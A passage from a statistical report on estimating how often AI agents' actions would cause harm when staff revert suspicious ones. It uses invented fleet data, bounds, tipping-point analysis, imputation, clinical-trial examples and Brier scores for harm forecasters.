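The bounds so far treat the shares in the log as exact. If the company wants to draw conclusions about future actions of the same kind, it must also allow for chance variation in the 10,000 it observed. Vansteelandt and colleagues call the uncertainty from missing outcomes ignorance and the uncertainty from a limited sample imprecision. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) had earlier drawn the same distinction using data from Slovenia's independence plebiscite. They showed that a common check, fitting one alternative model alongside the standard one, can be misleading.

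A simple approach is to extend each bound outward by 1.96 standard errors. Imbens and Manski (2004) showed in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that this is more than needed to cover the true rate rather than the whole range between the bounds. The true rate can't be close to both ends of a wide range, so only one end can cause an error. Each end then needs only 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence.

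For the original fleet, the standard errors are 0.11 points for the lower bound and 0.29 for the upper. The interval is

$$1.3\%-1.645\times0.11\%=1.1\%\quad\text{to}\quad 9.3\%+1.645\times0.29\%=9.8\%.$$

Under both earlier assumptions, the bounds of 2.9% and 5.3% widen to an interval of 2.4% to 5.6%. For the Kenyan blood samples, the bounds of 6.6% and 11.2% widen to an interval of 5.2% to 13.0%.

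If the bounds are close together, 1.645 is too small. With no missing data at all, the ordinary multiplier of 1.96 applies, and it would be odd for an interval to get narrower because a few outcomes went missing. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier $c$ that solves

$$\Phi\!\left(c+\frac{\text{width}}{s}\right)-\Phi(-c)=0.95,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the larger of the two standard errors. The solution moves from 1.96 when the width is zero to 1.645 when the width is several times $s$. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general proof relies on an unstated assumption, that one can estimate the width unusually precisely when it is small, and offered alternatives. The assumption holds in the simple missing-data case, because the width is just the share of missing cases, and its standard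 error shrinks to zero along with it.

Separating uncertainty due to missing outcomes (ignorance) from uncertainty due to limited sample size (imprecision) shows where to spend money. Sampling a hundred times as many actions would narrow the fleet's interval only from 1.1%–9.8% to 1.3%–9.3%, while learning the outcomes of half the reverted actions would narrow it by about four percentage points.

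### When nobody has seen any harm

Suppose a company runs 2,000 actions, reverts 40 of them on day 1, follows the other 1,960 to day 90 and sees no harm. The usual rule for zero events gives an upper limit of 3/1,960, or 0.15%, but this ignores the reversals. If all 40 would have caused harm, the rate without reversal is at least 2%. Allowing for sampling error among the 1,960 raises the limit to about 2.2%, or 2.6% if the share that staff revert could also vary by chance. The lower bound is zero because it's possible that none of the 40 would have caused harm.

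Several of the methods described so far fail when no harms are observed. The weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights. The bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, because no resample can contain a harm. Slud and Rubinstein's bounds are also zero for any finite $\rho$, because any finite multiple of a zero hazard is zero. Imbens and Manski's interval is unsuitable because it requires the observed outcomes to vary. The analyst should use exact binomial limits instead.

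Assuming that reverted actions were like others with the same score still leaves uncertainty about their risk. If 20 other high-score actions stayed in place without causing harm, the true risk at that score could still be as high as 14%. At that risk, five or six of the 40 reverted actions would have caused harm. To show a rate below 0.1% without any assumption about its reverted actions, a company must revert fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions.

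### Comparing two model versions

Bounds on the difference between two models widen quickly when both have reversals, as the earlier comparison of two invented models shows. The second model's 10,000 actions caused 120 harms and staff reverted 1,800, so its harm rate without reversal is between 1.2% and 19.2%. The first model's is between 1.3% and 9.3%. To bound the difference, Wang and colleagues subtract the highest value for one group from the lowest for the other, and then the lowest from the highest. The second model's rate could therefore be anywhere from 8.1 points lower than the first's to 17.9 points higher. The width of this range, 26 points, is the sum of the shares of actions reverted, 18% for the second model and 8% for the first.

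The two earlier assumptions bound the delayed-harm rate at 2.9% to 5.3% for the first model and 4.8% to 10.2% for the second. These ranges overlap slightly, so the second model's rate could still be up to half a percentage point lower than the first's.

An assumption that links the models is more effective. If the same share $q$ of reverted actions would have caused harm for both, the second model's rate exceeds the first's by

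$$\frac{(120+1{,}800\,q)-(130+800\,q)}{10{,}000}=\frac{1{,}000\,q-10}{10{,}000}.$$

The second model is therefore worse whenever $q$ is above 1%. With $q$ between 20% and 50%, it is worse by 1.9 to 4.9 points, and sampling error changes these figures by only a few tenths of a point.

The assumption of equal risk could fail if reviewers who revert more actions also revert milder ones. But if 20% of the first model's reverted actions were dangerous, the ranking would change only if fewer than 9.4% of the second model's were. A good way to check whether the difference is that large would be to have the same reviewers judge a random mix of reverted actions from both models, without knowing which model produced them.

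### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Slud and Rubinstein thought Peterson's bounds were generally too broad to be useful, even with modest censoring. Vansteelandt and colleagues also say that worst-case intervals are often extremely wide. They prefer to state a range of plausible assumptions, though they admit that choosing the range is partly subjective. The criticism is fair if the aim is to describe the harm rate precisely, but a company often needs to know only whether the rate is above or below some limit, and a wide interval can be enough for that.

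Suppose a customer with no reviewers will use the fleet's model only if its harm rate without reversal is below a certain limit. The table uses the intervals that include sampling error.

| Customer's limit (invented data) | No assumptions (1.1% to 9.8%) | Both assumptions (2.4% to 5.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rate is too high | Rate is too high |
| 2% | Undecided | Rate is too high |
| 4% | Undecided | Undecided |
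| 6% | Undecided | Rate is low enough |
| 10% | Rate is low enough | Rate is low enough |

The customer can decide without knowing anything about the reverted actions or how to model them if the limit is 1% or 10%. At 2% or 6%, the decision depends on one of the two assumptions, so the customer can ask for the evidence behind it.

If the limit is 4%, the existing data can't show whether the delayed-harm rate is below it, even with both assumptions. The weighted estimate of 2.9% and its whole interval, 2.3% to 3.5%, are below the limit, but they assume that the 800 reverted actions would have caused harm at the rate seen in the 200 that stayed in place. The customer would do better to wait for replays of a random sample of those 800, or to keep some reviewers.

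## Tipping-point analysis

Suppose the company with the invented fleet wants to tell a customer that fewer than 5% of its agents' actions would cause harm within 90 days if nobody reverted anything. The worst-case bounds of 1.3% and 9.3% don't show whether this is true, because 5% lies between them. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst assumes higher and higher rates of harm among the censored cases until the claim fails, then considers whether a rate that high is plausible.

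A 5% harm rate across the fleet's 10,000 actions would mean 500 harms, and the company saw 130. The claim therefore fails if at least 370 of the 800 reverted actions, or 46%, would have caused harm. Judging whether 46% is plausible is harder than calculating it.

### The procedure

1. State the conclusion and what would count as losing it.
2. Choose the censored cases whose outcomes are in doubt.
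3. Impute (fill in) their outcomes under an assumption slightly less favourable to the conclusion than independent censoring, then under a worse one, and so on.
4. Find the assumption at which the conclusion fails.
5. Decide whether that assumption is plausible.

To challenge a claim that a new model is safer than an old one, the analyst can assume that the new model's lost actions were more dangerous or that the old model's were safer. The second assumption is less favourable to the claim even though it implies less harm.

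The analyst needs to choose in advance whether the estimate or its confidence limit defines the tipping point, because the two reach zero at different points. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example in which a treatment improves patients' questionnaire scores. The analysis assumes that treated patients who didn't reply scored some number of points worse than predicted. The confidence interval first includes zero when that number is about 4.7, but the estimated benefit doesn't disappear until it reaches 7.2. An analyst who chooses between these thresholds after seeing the results can report whichever looks better.

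### Multiplying the hazard after censoring

Oodally and colleagues describe two families of methods, which they call model-based and ad hoc. The model-based method multiplies the hazard of each chosen case by a number $\delta$ from the moment it leaves follow-up. If $S(t)$ is the survival curve estimated from comparable cases still under observation, a case censored at time $c$ has the following chance of remaining unharmed to a later time $t$:

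$$\Pr(T>t\mid T>c)=\left(\frac{S(t)}{S(c)}\right)^{\delta}.$$

Setting $\delta=1$ gives independent censoring. Values above 1 mean the lost cases are more dangerous, and values below 1 mean they are safer. Slud and Rubinstein called this ratio $\rho$. They chose a range for it and calculated bounds, whereas here the analyst looks for the value at which the claim fails.

Oodally and colleagues cite two earlier accounts of the method, one by Lipkovich and colleagues (2016) and the other *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, by Jackson, White and colleagues (2014). Jackson and colleagues reanalysed an HIV-prevention trial with 821 women in Tanzania. Only 55 became infected, while 142 were lost to follow-up and 165 left the analysis because they became pregnant. Unprotected sex can lead to both pregnancy and HIV infection, so the women who left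 because of pregnancy were probably at higher risk of infection than those who stayed.

In the original data, younger women, women who drank more and women who had recently arrived at the site appeared more likely to become infected. Jackson and colleagues multiplied the hazard after censoring by values from 0.05 to about 22,000, a range that approaches the extremes in which none or all of the censored women become infected. The link with age held throughout. The link with drinking weakened steadily as the assumed hazard rose. The link with recent arrival held under small departures from independent censoring but weakened sharply under larger ones, so an analyst who had tried only small departures would have wrongly called it robust.

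Jackson and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people for each of several multipliers. They measured how often the 95% intervals for the difference between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups contained the true value. For a standard analysis that assumed independent censoring, this was 94% of the time when the true hazard after censoring was 2.7 times the usual one, 66% at 20 times, and 10% at 148 times. The $\delta$ method kept the rate between 93% and 96%, but only because they supplied the correct multiplier, which nobody knows in practice.

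These results concern comparisons between groups. If people leave both groups of a trial for similar reasons, Jackson and colleagues expect the standard comparison to change little, because the errors largely cancel. A single harm rate has no second group to cancel the error, so even a moderate multiplier can matter. The method still works for a single rate, and Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2016) applied it to a survey of HIV prevalence in which some people's HIV status was missing, in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*.

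A constant multiplier may be too simple. Law and Jackson (2015) point out in *Time-to-event studies* that the change in hazard could vary over time or apply to only some of the censored cases. For example, a reverted firewall change might have been most dangerous in its first week, before a routine scan would have found the open port.

### Assigning harm to a number of cases

One of the ad hoc methods, landmark sampling, is easier to explain to a customer. The analyst picks $\kappa$ of the censored cases at random and assumes that each had the event when it was censored. To treat the censored cases as safer, the analyst instead assumes that $\kappa$ of them stayed free of the event until the end of the study.

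In Oodally and colleagues' version, the cases not picked remain censored. For the fleet, this gives the remaining reverted actions the average risk of 1.4%, which adds about six harms, so the claim fails at $\kappa=364$ instead of 370. A company can avoid this complication by stating that the other reverted actions would have caused no harm.

Oodally and colleagues warn that it is extreme to assume an immediate event for any individual patient. This matters less for a 90-day harm rate, because harms on day 1 and day 89 count equally.

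The other ad hoc method, percentile sampling, gives each lost case a random outcome from the worst (or best) few per cent of observed times. Neither method has much theoretical justification, according to Oodally and colleagues, but drug companies and regulators use both because they are simple.

### Multiple imputation

Filling in each missing outcome once would treat guesses as observations and make the result look too precise. Multiple imputation fills them in many times. For a reverted action and a chosen $\delta$, one round works like this:

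1. Estimate the survival curve from a random resample of the data, so that uncertainty about the curve carries over into the result.
2. Raise the curve to the power $\delta$ from the day of the reversal, as in the formula above.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and find the day on which the new curve falls to that number. This is the imputed date of harm. If the curve is still above the number on day 90, the action counts as unharmed.

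In the fleet, 80% of the high-score actions left in place had caused no harm by day 90. With $\delta=2.8$, the curve for a reverted action falls to $0.8^{2.8}$, or 0.54, by that day. A draw of 0.7 therefore produces a harm before day 90, but a draw of 0.4 does not.

After filling in all 800 outcomes, the analyst calculates the harm rate and starts again with a new resample. If there are $M$ rounds, Rubin's rules give the average of the $M$ rates as the estimate, and its variance is

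$$\bar W+\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)B,$$

where $\bar W$ is the average of the ordinary sampling variances and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between rounds. Jackson and colleagues used 200 rounds for the HIV trial but only 10 for each simulated dataset, to save computing time.

They resampled whole people and refitted a Cox model to each sample. A Cox model doesn't assume a particular shape for the survival curve. Oodally and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve, partly because it can predict beyond the observed period. A company that has followed similar actions for the full 90 days doesn't need to predict beyond that, so it can avoid assuming a Weibull curve.

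Because all the fleet's reversals happened on day 1, a formula gives the same average rate as imputation. Imputation is more useful when reversals are spread over many days or when the claim compares two curves. It also gives a confidence interval, but an approximate interval is enough here. The estimated rate reaches 5% when reverted actions have 2.8 times the hazard of other high-score actions. The upper 95% limit reaches 5% at only about twice the hazard, when the estimated rate is 4.2% and 36% of the reverted actions would have caused harm. These two multipliers are far apart because the 20% risk is estimated from only 200 actions, and multiplying the hazard also multiplies its uncertainty.

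### Two cancer trials

Oodally and colleagues tried the methods on two trials in which many more patients dropped out of one group than the other, using patient data reconstructed from published survival curves. Both trials had concluded that the new drug worked. Oodally and colleagues considered that conclusion overturned when the upper confidence limit of the hazard ratio reached 1. Their simulated trials, described earlier, illustrate the bias but don't test the tipping-point methods.

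CodeBreaK 200, the lung cancer trial mentioned earlier, compared a new drug, sotorasib, with an older one, docetaxel. The event was death or growth of the cancer. According to FDA slides, 20 of the 23 docetaxel patients who never received a dose had asked to leave or withdrawn consent. If these patients were healthier than average, losing them made docetaxel look worse than it was, so the analysis assumes that the docetaxel dropouts did well.

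ExteNET compared neratinib with a placebo in early breast cancer. More patients dropped out of the neratinib group, so the analysis assumes that the neratinib dropouts had poor outcomes.

| | CodeBreaK 200 | ExteNET |
|---|---|---|
| Early dropouts varied | 21 on docetaxel | 97 on neratinib |
| Hazard ratio before imputation | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.86) | 0.72 (0.56 to 0.92) |
| Tipping point for $\delta$ | 0.45 (hazard 55% lower) | 2.2 (hazard 120% higher) |
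| Tipping point for $\kappa$ | 5 patients event-free to the end | 15 patients with an immediate event |
| Tipping point for percentile sampling | Best 45% of times | Worst 55% of times |

The percentages in different rows measure different things, so the 55% result is not necessarily more robust than the 45% one.

It is hard to say whether CodeBreaK 200 is robust, even with these numbers. A $\delta$ of 0.45 means that the docetaxel dropouts would have had 0.45/0.66 = 0.68 times the hazard of patients on sotorasib. Oodally and colleagues think this improbable, because patients who left were unlikely to find a treatment better than sotorasib. But they also plotted the survival curve at the tipping point, thought it didn't look overly optimistic, and concluded that the trial may lack robustness. The $\kappa$ result is ambiguous too. Five out of 21 patients is a small number, but those five would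 have to survive to the end of the study without their cancer growing, and half the patients on docetaxel had died or had their cancer grow within about 4.5 months.

For ExteNET, Oodally and colleagues calculate that the neratinib dropouts would have needed about three times the placebo group's hazard, which they call highly improbable. They appear to have made a mistake by dividing 2.2 by the hazard ratio of 0.72. Patients on neratinib had 0.72 times the placebo group's hazard, so the right calculation is 2.2 × 0.72, or about 1.6 times. A hazard 1.6 times as high is a much milder assumption for patients who may have left because of side effects or worsening health.

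The $\kappa$ result also makes ExteNET look less secure. Oodally and colleagues suggest comparing $\kappa$ with the number of events expected at the rate seen in either group. About 8% of neratinib patients and 11% of placebo patients had an event, so we would expect 8 to 11 events among the 97 dropouts, and the conclusion fails if there were 15.

*Tipping point analysis examples*, a guide to Oodally and Wang's tipse software for these methods, repeats the CodeBreaK 200 analysis and finds a tipping point of 4 patients instead of 5. For the $\delta$ method, the software outputs "40% hazard multiplication", which the guide describes as a 40% lower hazard. The output probably means that the hazard is multiplied by 0.4, making it 60% lower, because the guide uses only steps of 0.1 and 0.4 is the first step past the paper's 0.45. The dropouts' hazard would then be 0.6 times that of sotorasib patients,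 not 0.9 times as the guide says. Reporting the multiplier and what it multiplies avoids this confusion.

### The claim that the rate is under 5%

As with the odds ratios and $\rho$ earlier, the value of $\delta$ at which the claim fails depends heavily on which actions the analyst compares the reverted ones with. Among all 9,200 actions left in place, 1.4% caused harm. For 46% of the reverted actions to cause harm, their hazard would have to be

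$$\delta=\frac{\log(1-0.4625)}{\log(1-0.0141)}\approx 44$$

times as high. Among the high-score actions left in place, 20% caused harm, and the same calculation gives 2.8.

Readers will probably accept a claim that holds unless reverted actions were 44 times as dangerous as the others. They may not accept it if the figure given is 2.8, since reviewers who read the actions could easily have picked out the worse ones, even though both figures describe the same 370 harms.

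| Claim about the rate without reversal (invented data) | Reverted actions that must cause harm for it to fail | $\delta$ compared with all actions left in place | $\delta$ compared with high-score actions left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 9% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Under 3% | 21% | 17 | 1.1 |
| Under 4% | 34% | 29 | 1.8 |
| Under 5% | 46% | 44 | 2.8 |
| Under 6% | 59% | 62 | 4.0 |

A claim of "under 3%" fails if the reverted actions were just 7% more hazardous than others with the same scores, although it seems to hold for any difference smaller than seventeenfold. A claim of "under 2%" fails even if they were equally hazardous. A claim of "under 10%" has no tipping point, because 800 more harms would raise the rate only to 9.3%.

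Percentile sampling has the same problem. If the analyst draws outcomes for the reverted actions from all the actions left in place, the claim of "under 5%" fails only when the draws are limited to the worst 3%. If the analyst draws from high-score actions alone, the claim fails when the draws are limited to the worst 43%.

The multiplier shrinks further if reviewers record their own ratings. In the earlier version of the fleet with ratings, half of the "worrying" actions left in place caused harm, compared with a tenth of those rated "probably fine". Staff reverted 500 "worrying" actions and 300 "probably fine" ones. These reverted actions would need only 1.5 times the hazard of unreverted actions with the same rating to produce 370 harms.

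In the version of the fleet with recorded ratings, the expected rate without reversal is 4.1% instead of 2.9%, which is closer to 5%. This doesn't necessarily weaken the claim, because the ratings account for much of what reviewers knew, so we should expect a smaller remaining difference between reverted and unreverted actions. Whether a multiplier is plausible depends on what the comparison leaves out. The company should compare reverted actions with the most similar unreverted actions available, and also report the plain count, 370 out of 800, which doesn't depend on the comparison.

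### Adding abandoned sessions

Some claims depend on more than one kind of lost case. In the extended fleet, users also abandoned 900 low-score actions on day 1, leaving 121 observed harms. Let $p$ be the share of the 800 reverted actions that would have caused harm (written $q$ in earlier sections) and let $q$ now be the share of the 900 abandoned actions that did. The claim fails when

$$800p+900q\ge 379.$$

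The claim fails once $q$ reaches 24% if $p$ is 20%, or 11% if $p$ is 35%. The table gives the rate without reversal for several combinations of $p$ and $q$.

| Share of reverted actions, $p$ (invented data) | $q$ = 1.5% | $q$ = 4% | $q$ = 8.5% | $q$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 35% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 43% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

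The first three values of $q$ are the lower limit, estimate and upper limit from the traced sample of abandoned actions. The lowest and highest values of $p$ are the limits from the five-day monitor outage. The claim holds in most of this range, but it fails when $p$ is 43% and $q$ is at least 4%, which is the best estimate of $q$. An analyst who varied only the assumption about reverted actions, and assumed that abandoned actions were as safe as other low-score ones, would have found that the claim held across the whole outage interval.

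Oodally and colleagues recommend displaying such combinations as a heatmap, with separate assumptions for the two groups in a trial. *Tipping Point Analysis for Survival Endpoints*, the manual for Oodally and Wang's software, explains how to give each group its own range. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that the evoke and evoke+ trials used two-way analyses to look for combinations of assumptions that would change the conclusion.

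It is usually better to make a separate assumption for each cause of loss than to apply one multiplier to every lost case. In a second analysis, Jackson and colleagues changed the hazard only for women who left because of pregnancy. The results were less sensitive than before because the analysis assumed independent censoring for everyone else. Jackson and colleagues say it is safe to leave the hazard unchanged for people who reach the end of the study. For agents, as noted earlier, a change of model version can make that assumption unsafe.

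A company can also divide the reversals by reason. Suppose staff reverted 600 of the 800 actions because they looked dangerous and 200 because they were duplicates, and that 5% of the duplicates would have caused harm. The original claim then fails only if at least 360 of the 600 suspicious actions, or 60%, would have caused harm. This tipping point is higher than the 46% for all 800 actions, but we should also expect a higher rate of harm among the suspicious actions than among all 800, because the suspicious group excludes the mostly harmless duplicates.

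A full grid becomes hard to read with three or four causes of loss. The analyst can fix the values for causes with good evidence at their best estimates, vary the values for the two causes that matter most, and then repeat the table with the fixed values set to their limits.

### Choosing a plausible range

The best evidence about lost cases comes from tracing some of them. *Imputation of Missing Data for Time-to-Event Endpoints Using Retrieved Dropouts* uses patients who stopped treatment but remained under observation to fill in outcomes for those who disappeared. The traced users of abandoned sessions can be used in the same way. Their outcomes give a range of 1.5% to 8.5% for $q$, far below the 24% at which the claim fails if $p$ is 20%.

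The evidence for reverted actions is less direct. The estimate of $p$ was about 25% from the outage and 30% from the replay example, which assumed that half of the dangerous conditions left behind led to harm. For $p$ to reach 46%, 77% of those conditions would have to lead to harm. Taken together, this evidence makes the claim of "under 5%" likely but not certain. A promise that the upper confidence limit is below 5% is hard to defend, because it fails once $p$ reaches 36%.

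Another approach is to assign dropouts the risk of a known group. *Reference‐based sensitivity analysis for time‐to‐event data* (Atkinson, Kenward and colleagues, 2019) considers patients who leave a trial and return to usual care. A natural assumption is that their hazard becomes that of the control group. In tipse's ExteNET example, this means multiplying the neratinib dropouts' hazard by 1.26. The hazard ratio rises only from 0.793 to 0.807, with an upper limit of 0.96, so the conclusion holds under that assumption.

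For the fleet, the actions left in place provide similar reference points. If the 800 reverted actions had the same 20% risk as other high-score actions, the claim would hold comfortably. If they had the same 50% risk as the actions that reviewers called worrying but left in place, there would be 400 additional harms and the claim would fail.

When there is little direct evidence, Jackson and colleagues recommend asking subject experts for the range, or even for a full probability distribution. The company could show its reviewers a random mix of high-score actions, some reverted and some left in place, without saying which are which or what happened afterwards. The reviewers would estimate how many of every hundred caused harm or would have done. Asking for counts helps because few people have any intuition about hazard ratios. The company can then check the estimates for the actions left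 in place against what happened. If the reviewers expect 30% of those to have caused harm and 20% did, their estimate for the reverted actions is probably too high as well.

Whatever the method, Oodally and colleagues advise setting the rules for the range before running the analysis, because the results may unconsciously influence how people interpret it. For the fleet, the written plan should include the claim, whether it refers to the estimate or the upper limit, which losses will vary, the comparison group and the evidence for each range. The company should finish the plan before anyone calculates the harm rate.

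### Can analysts choose the range that suits them?

An analyst who already knows that the claim fails at 46% can say that nothing above 45% is plausible. The dispute over CodeBreaK 200 shows that this worry is realistic. Pink Sheet's *US FDA In No Hurry To Withdraw Amgen’s Lumakras* reports that the FDA and Amgen, which makes sotorasib, both presented numerous sensitivity and tipping-point analyses with different assumptions. Amgen said the benefit held up, while the FDA said its analyses raised doubts about the result. Oodally and colleagues report that Amgen called the FDA's assumptions too optimistic about docetaxel.

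Targeted Oncology (2024) reports that the FDA's advisers sided with the agency, voting 10 to 2 that the main result could not be reliably interpreted, and that the FDA later refused full approval and required another study. The vote doesn't show whose tipping-point assumptions were right, because the advisers also thought the benefit was small, and the FDA had other concerns, including patients who switched from docetaxel to sotorasib.

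The objection applies mainly to the last step of the procedure. Changing the range doesn't change the tipping point, as long as the analyst searches far enough to find it. Even if the company declares 45% the highest plausible share, 370 harms among the reverted actions would still defeat the claim. The company has more room to mislead in its choice of comparison group, because "44 times the hazard" is true and sounds reassuring.

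Writing the plan in advance removes much of this freedom, though a company can still write a plan that favors itself. It helps if someone with the opposite interest, such as the customer, sets the range before seeing the results. The company can also publish the full table of rates, so that a customer who thinks half of the reverted actions would have caused harm can see that the claim fails at that rate.

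## Scoring a harm forecaster whose warnings trigger reversals

A monitor can give each action a forecast, such as a 20% chance of harm within 90 days, instead of a suspicion score. If staff leave the actions in place, they can check the 20% forecasts by waiting 90 days and seeing whether about 20% of those actions caused harm. But if they revert actions because the forecasts are high, they prevent most of the harms that would have shown whether the forecasts were accurate. The forecasts then cause the censoring, mainly among the actions with the highest predicted risk.

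Suppose the monitor in the invented fleet forecasts a 1% risk of harm for each of the 9,000 low-score actions and a 20% risk for each of the 1,000 high-score ones. Staff reverted 800 of the high-score actions and left 200 in place. Of those 200, 40 caused harm, so the 20% forecast looks exactly right. Of all 1,000, only 4% caused harm, so the same forecast looks five times too high.

### Learning from harms that never happened

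Training a forecaster on such a log is as difficult as checking one. If the company labels the reverted actions harmless and retrains the monitor, the new version will forecast 4% for high-score actions. That forecast is correct for harm under current oversight, but staff need to know the risk without reversal to decide what to revert. If they revert only actions with a forecast above 10%, they will now leave all 1,000 high-score actions in place. About 200 of those will cause harm if the true risk is 20%. Retraining on those results would bring the forecast back up to 20%, and the reversals would resume.

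*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes the same problem in hospitals. If doctors consistently treat a group of high-risk patients in time, those patients never have the adverse event, and a model trained on their records learns to rate their symptoms as low-risk. Doctors who trust the model may then stop giving such patients the treatment that prevented the adverse event.

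Dyagilev and Saria demonstrated this with an invented disease, SyntheticFlu. Each simulated patient has a temperature and a white blood cell count, both on a ten-step scale. Temperature tends to rise in half the patients, and cell count in the other half. A patient who reaches step 10 on either scale dies. At steps 6 to 9, a doctor may give a treatment that returns the patient to a safe level. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 patients to predict death within the next ten time steps, then tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows how well the regression separated patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

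| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 |
| 10% chance for high temperature | Same as in training | 0.978 |
| 10% chance for high temperature | None | 0.963 |
| 30% chance for high temperature | None | 0.769 |
| 30% chance for high temperature | 30% chance for high cell count | 0.510 |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance. The second row is more worrying for a company that runs agents, because the model does well when doctors treat patients the same way in training and testing. A harm forecaster could likewise do well on logs collected under the same oversight as its training data, then fail once staff change which actions they revert.

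Dyagilev and Saria's remedy is to train on comparisons of severity instead of on outcomes. Each comparison identifies the sicker of two patients, based on an expert's judgement or a guideline, and the model learns a score that agrees with these comparisons and changes smoothly over time. This score achieved at least 0.973 in all five simulations. However, the test favored the method because the comparisons came from the same two measurements that determined who died.

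They also applied the method to the intensive-care records of 16,234 adults at a Boston hospital. Using a guideline for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they generated 12,000 comparisons between patients at different stages of the illness. Their best score put 95% of held-out pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for APACHE II, a widely used severity score. At predicting septic shock within 48 hours, it achieved 0.878 and a model trained directly on outcomes achieved 0.864, a difference within the margin of error. But the training and test patients came from the same hospital, so these records could not be used to test what happens when treatment changes, and the only evidence for the failure comes from the simulation.

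Reviewers could compare pairs of agent actions, including reverted ones, in the same way. The resulting score would rank actions by apparent danger, but converting it into a probability of harm would require some observed outcomes.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Let $\hat S_i(t)$ be the forecast chance that action $i$ causes no harm by day $t$. With complete data, the score is

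$$BS(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbf 1\{T_i>t\}-\hat S_i(t)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{T_i>t\}$ is 1 if the action is still unharmed after day $t$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A high-score action in the fleet has $\hat S=0.8$, so it adds $0.2^2=0.04$ to the sum if it causes no harm and $0.8^2=0.64$ if it does.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019) show in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* that the expected score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. The second, which no forecaster can reduce, is the average of $S_i(t)\,[1-S_i(t)]$, where $S_i$ is the true chance of no harm. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, but that score isn't zero. If 20% of the reverted actions would have caused harm, the fleet's forecasts are all correct and score 0.025. A forecaster that gave every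 action a zero chance of harm would score 0.029, so very different forecasters can get similar scores when harm is rare.

Graf and colleagues adapted the score to censored data in 1999 by using IPCW. Let $G_i(t)$ be the chance that action $i$ remains under follow-up past day $t$. The weighted score is

$$BS_{\text{IPCW}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\hat S_i(t)^2\,\mathbf 1\{\text{harm seen by }t\}}{G_i(T_i^-)}+\frac{(1-\hat S_i(t))^2\,\mathbf 1\{\text{followed unharmed past }t\}}{G_i(t)}\right],$$

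where $T_i^-$ means just before the harm. An action lost before day $t$ adds nothing, and the remaining actions stand in for it.

Graf and colleagues estimated $G$ with a single Kaplan–Meier curve for all cases, which is still the most common choice. In 2006 Gerds and Schumacher extended the method to weights that depend on recorded characteristics. For the fleet, if the weights depend on the suspicion score, each high-score action left in place counts five times and the forecaster's score is 0.025. With a single curve, every action left in place has the same weight of 1/0.92, and the forecaster's score is 0.013. The forecaster looks almost twice as good with the single curve because the hard cases, the high-score actions, have mostly dropped out.

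*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) also warns that Brier scores depend crucially on a good estimate of the censoring distribution.

### When the weighted score rewards bad forecasts

More detailed weights can also reward wrong forecasts. Kvamme and Borgan consider cases whose recorded characteristics reveal exactly when follow-up will end. For any later date, the best-scoring forecast is that the event is certain to have happened by then, whatever the true risk. The AI agent that greatly underestimated survival in a US health survey probably did so for the same reason.

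A fixed reversal rule can have this effect. Suppose a rule reverts every high-score action on day 10, after 30 of them have caused harm. Those 30 are the only high-score actions with a known 90-day outcome. A forecaster that gave all 1,000 a 100% chance of harm would get a perfect score on them, while a correct forecast of 20% would lose 0.64 on each. (If the rule acts on day 1, before any harm, the forecasts for high-score actions don't affect the score at all.)

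Kvamme and Borgan found signs of this in data from KKBox, a music streaming service. They compared a survival model of when customers cancel with classifiers that discarded every customer whose follow-up had ended too early, which makes cancellation look more common than it is. With the usual single-curve weights, the classifiers still scored better over longer periods. With weights based on customers' characteristics, the survival model did better for most periods, though the result depended heavily on where Kvamme and Borgan capped the weights.

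Their solution is to score each case only up to the date its follow-up was scheduled to end. This needs no estimate of $G$, and on the KKBox data it favoured the survival model. A company can use this method for censoring at the end of a study, because it knows that an action executed 30 days ago has only 30 days of data. The company can't use it for reversals, because when an action causes harm before staff revert it, nobody knows when they would have reverted it.

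### Bounds without assumptions about the reverted actions

Komiyama and Matsuda calculate the lowest and highest Brier scores compatible with the data, whatever the dependence between harm and censoring. The reasoning resembles that for bounds on the harm rate. A censored action adds either $(1-\hat S)^2$ or $\hat S^2$ to the sum, depending on whether it would have stayed harmless. The lower bound uses the smaller number for every censored action and the upper bound uses the larger one. The two numbers differ by

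$$\bigl|(1-\hat S)^2-\hat S^2\bigr|=|1-2\hat S|,$$

so the distance between the bounds is the sum of this quantity over the censored actions, divided by the total number of actions.

| Group (invented data) | Actions | Lowest possible sum | Highest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, left in place | 9,000 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| High score, left in place | 200 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| High score, reverted | 800 | 32.0 | 512.0 |
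| All | 10,000 | 153.1 | 633.1 |

Dividing by 10,000 gives bounds of 0.015 and 0.063. The 0.013 from the single-curve weights is outside this range, so it is wrong whatever the reverted actions would have done. The weighted score of 0.025 is possible, but it relies on the reverted actions having a 20% risk. If $q$ is the share of them that would have caused harm, the score is

$$0.0153+0.048\,q.$$

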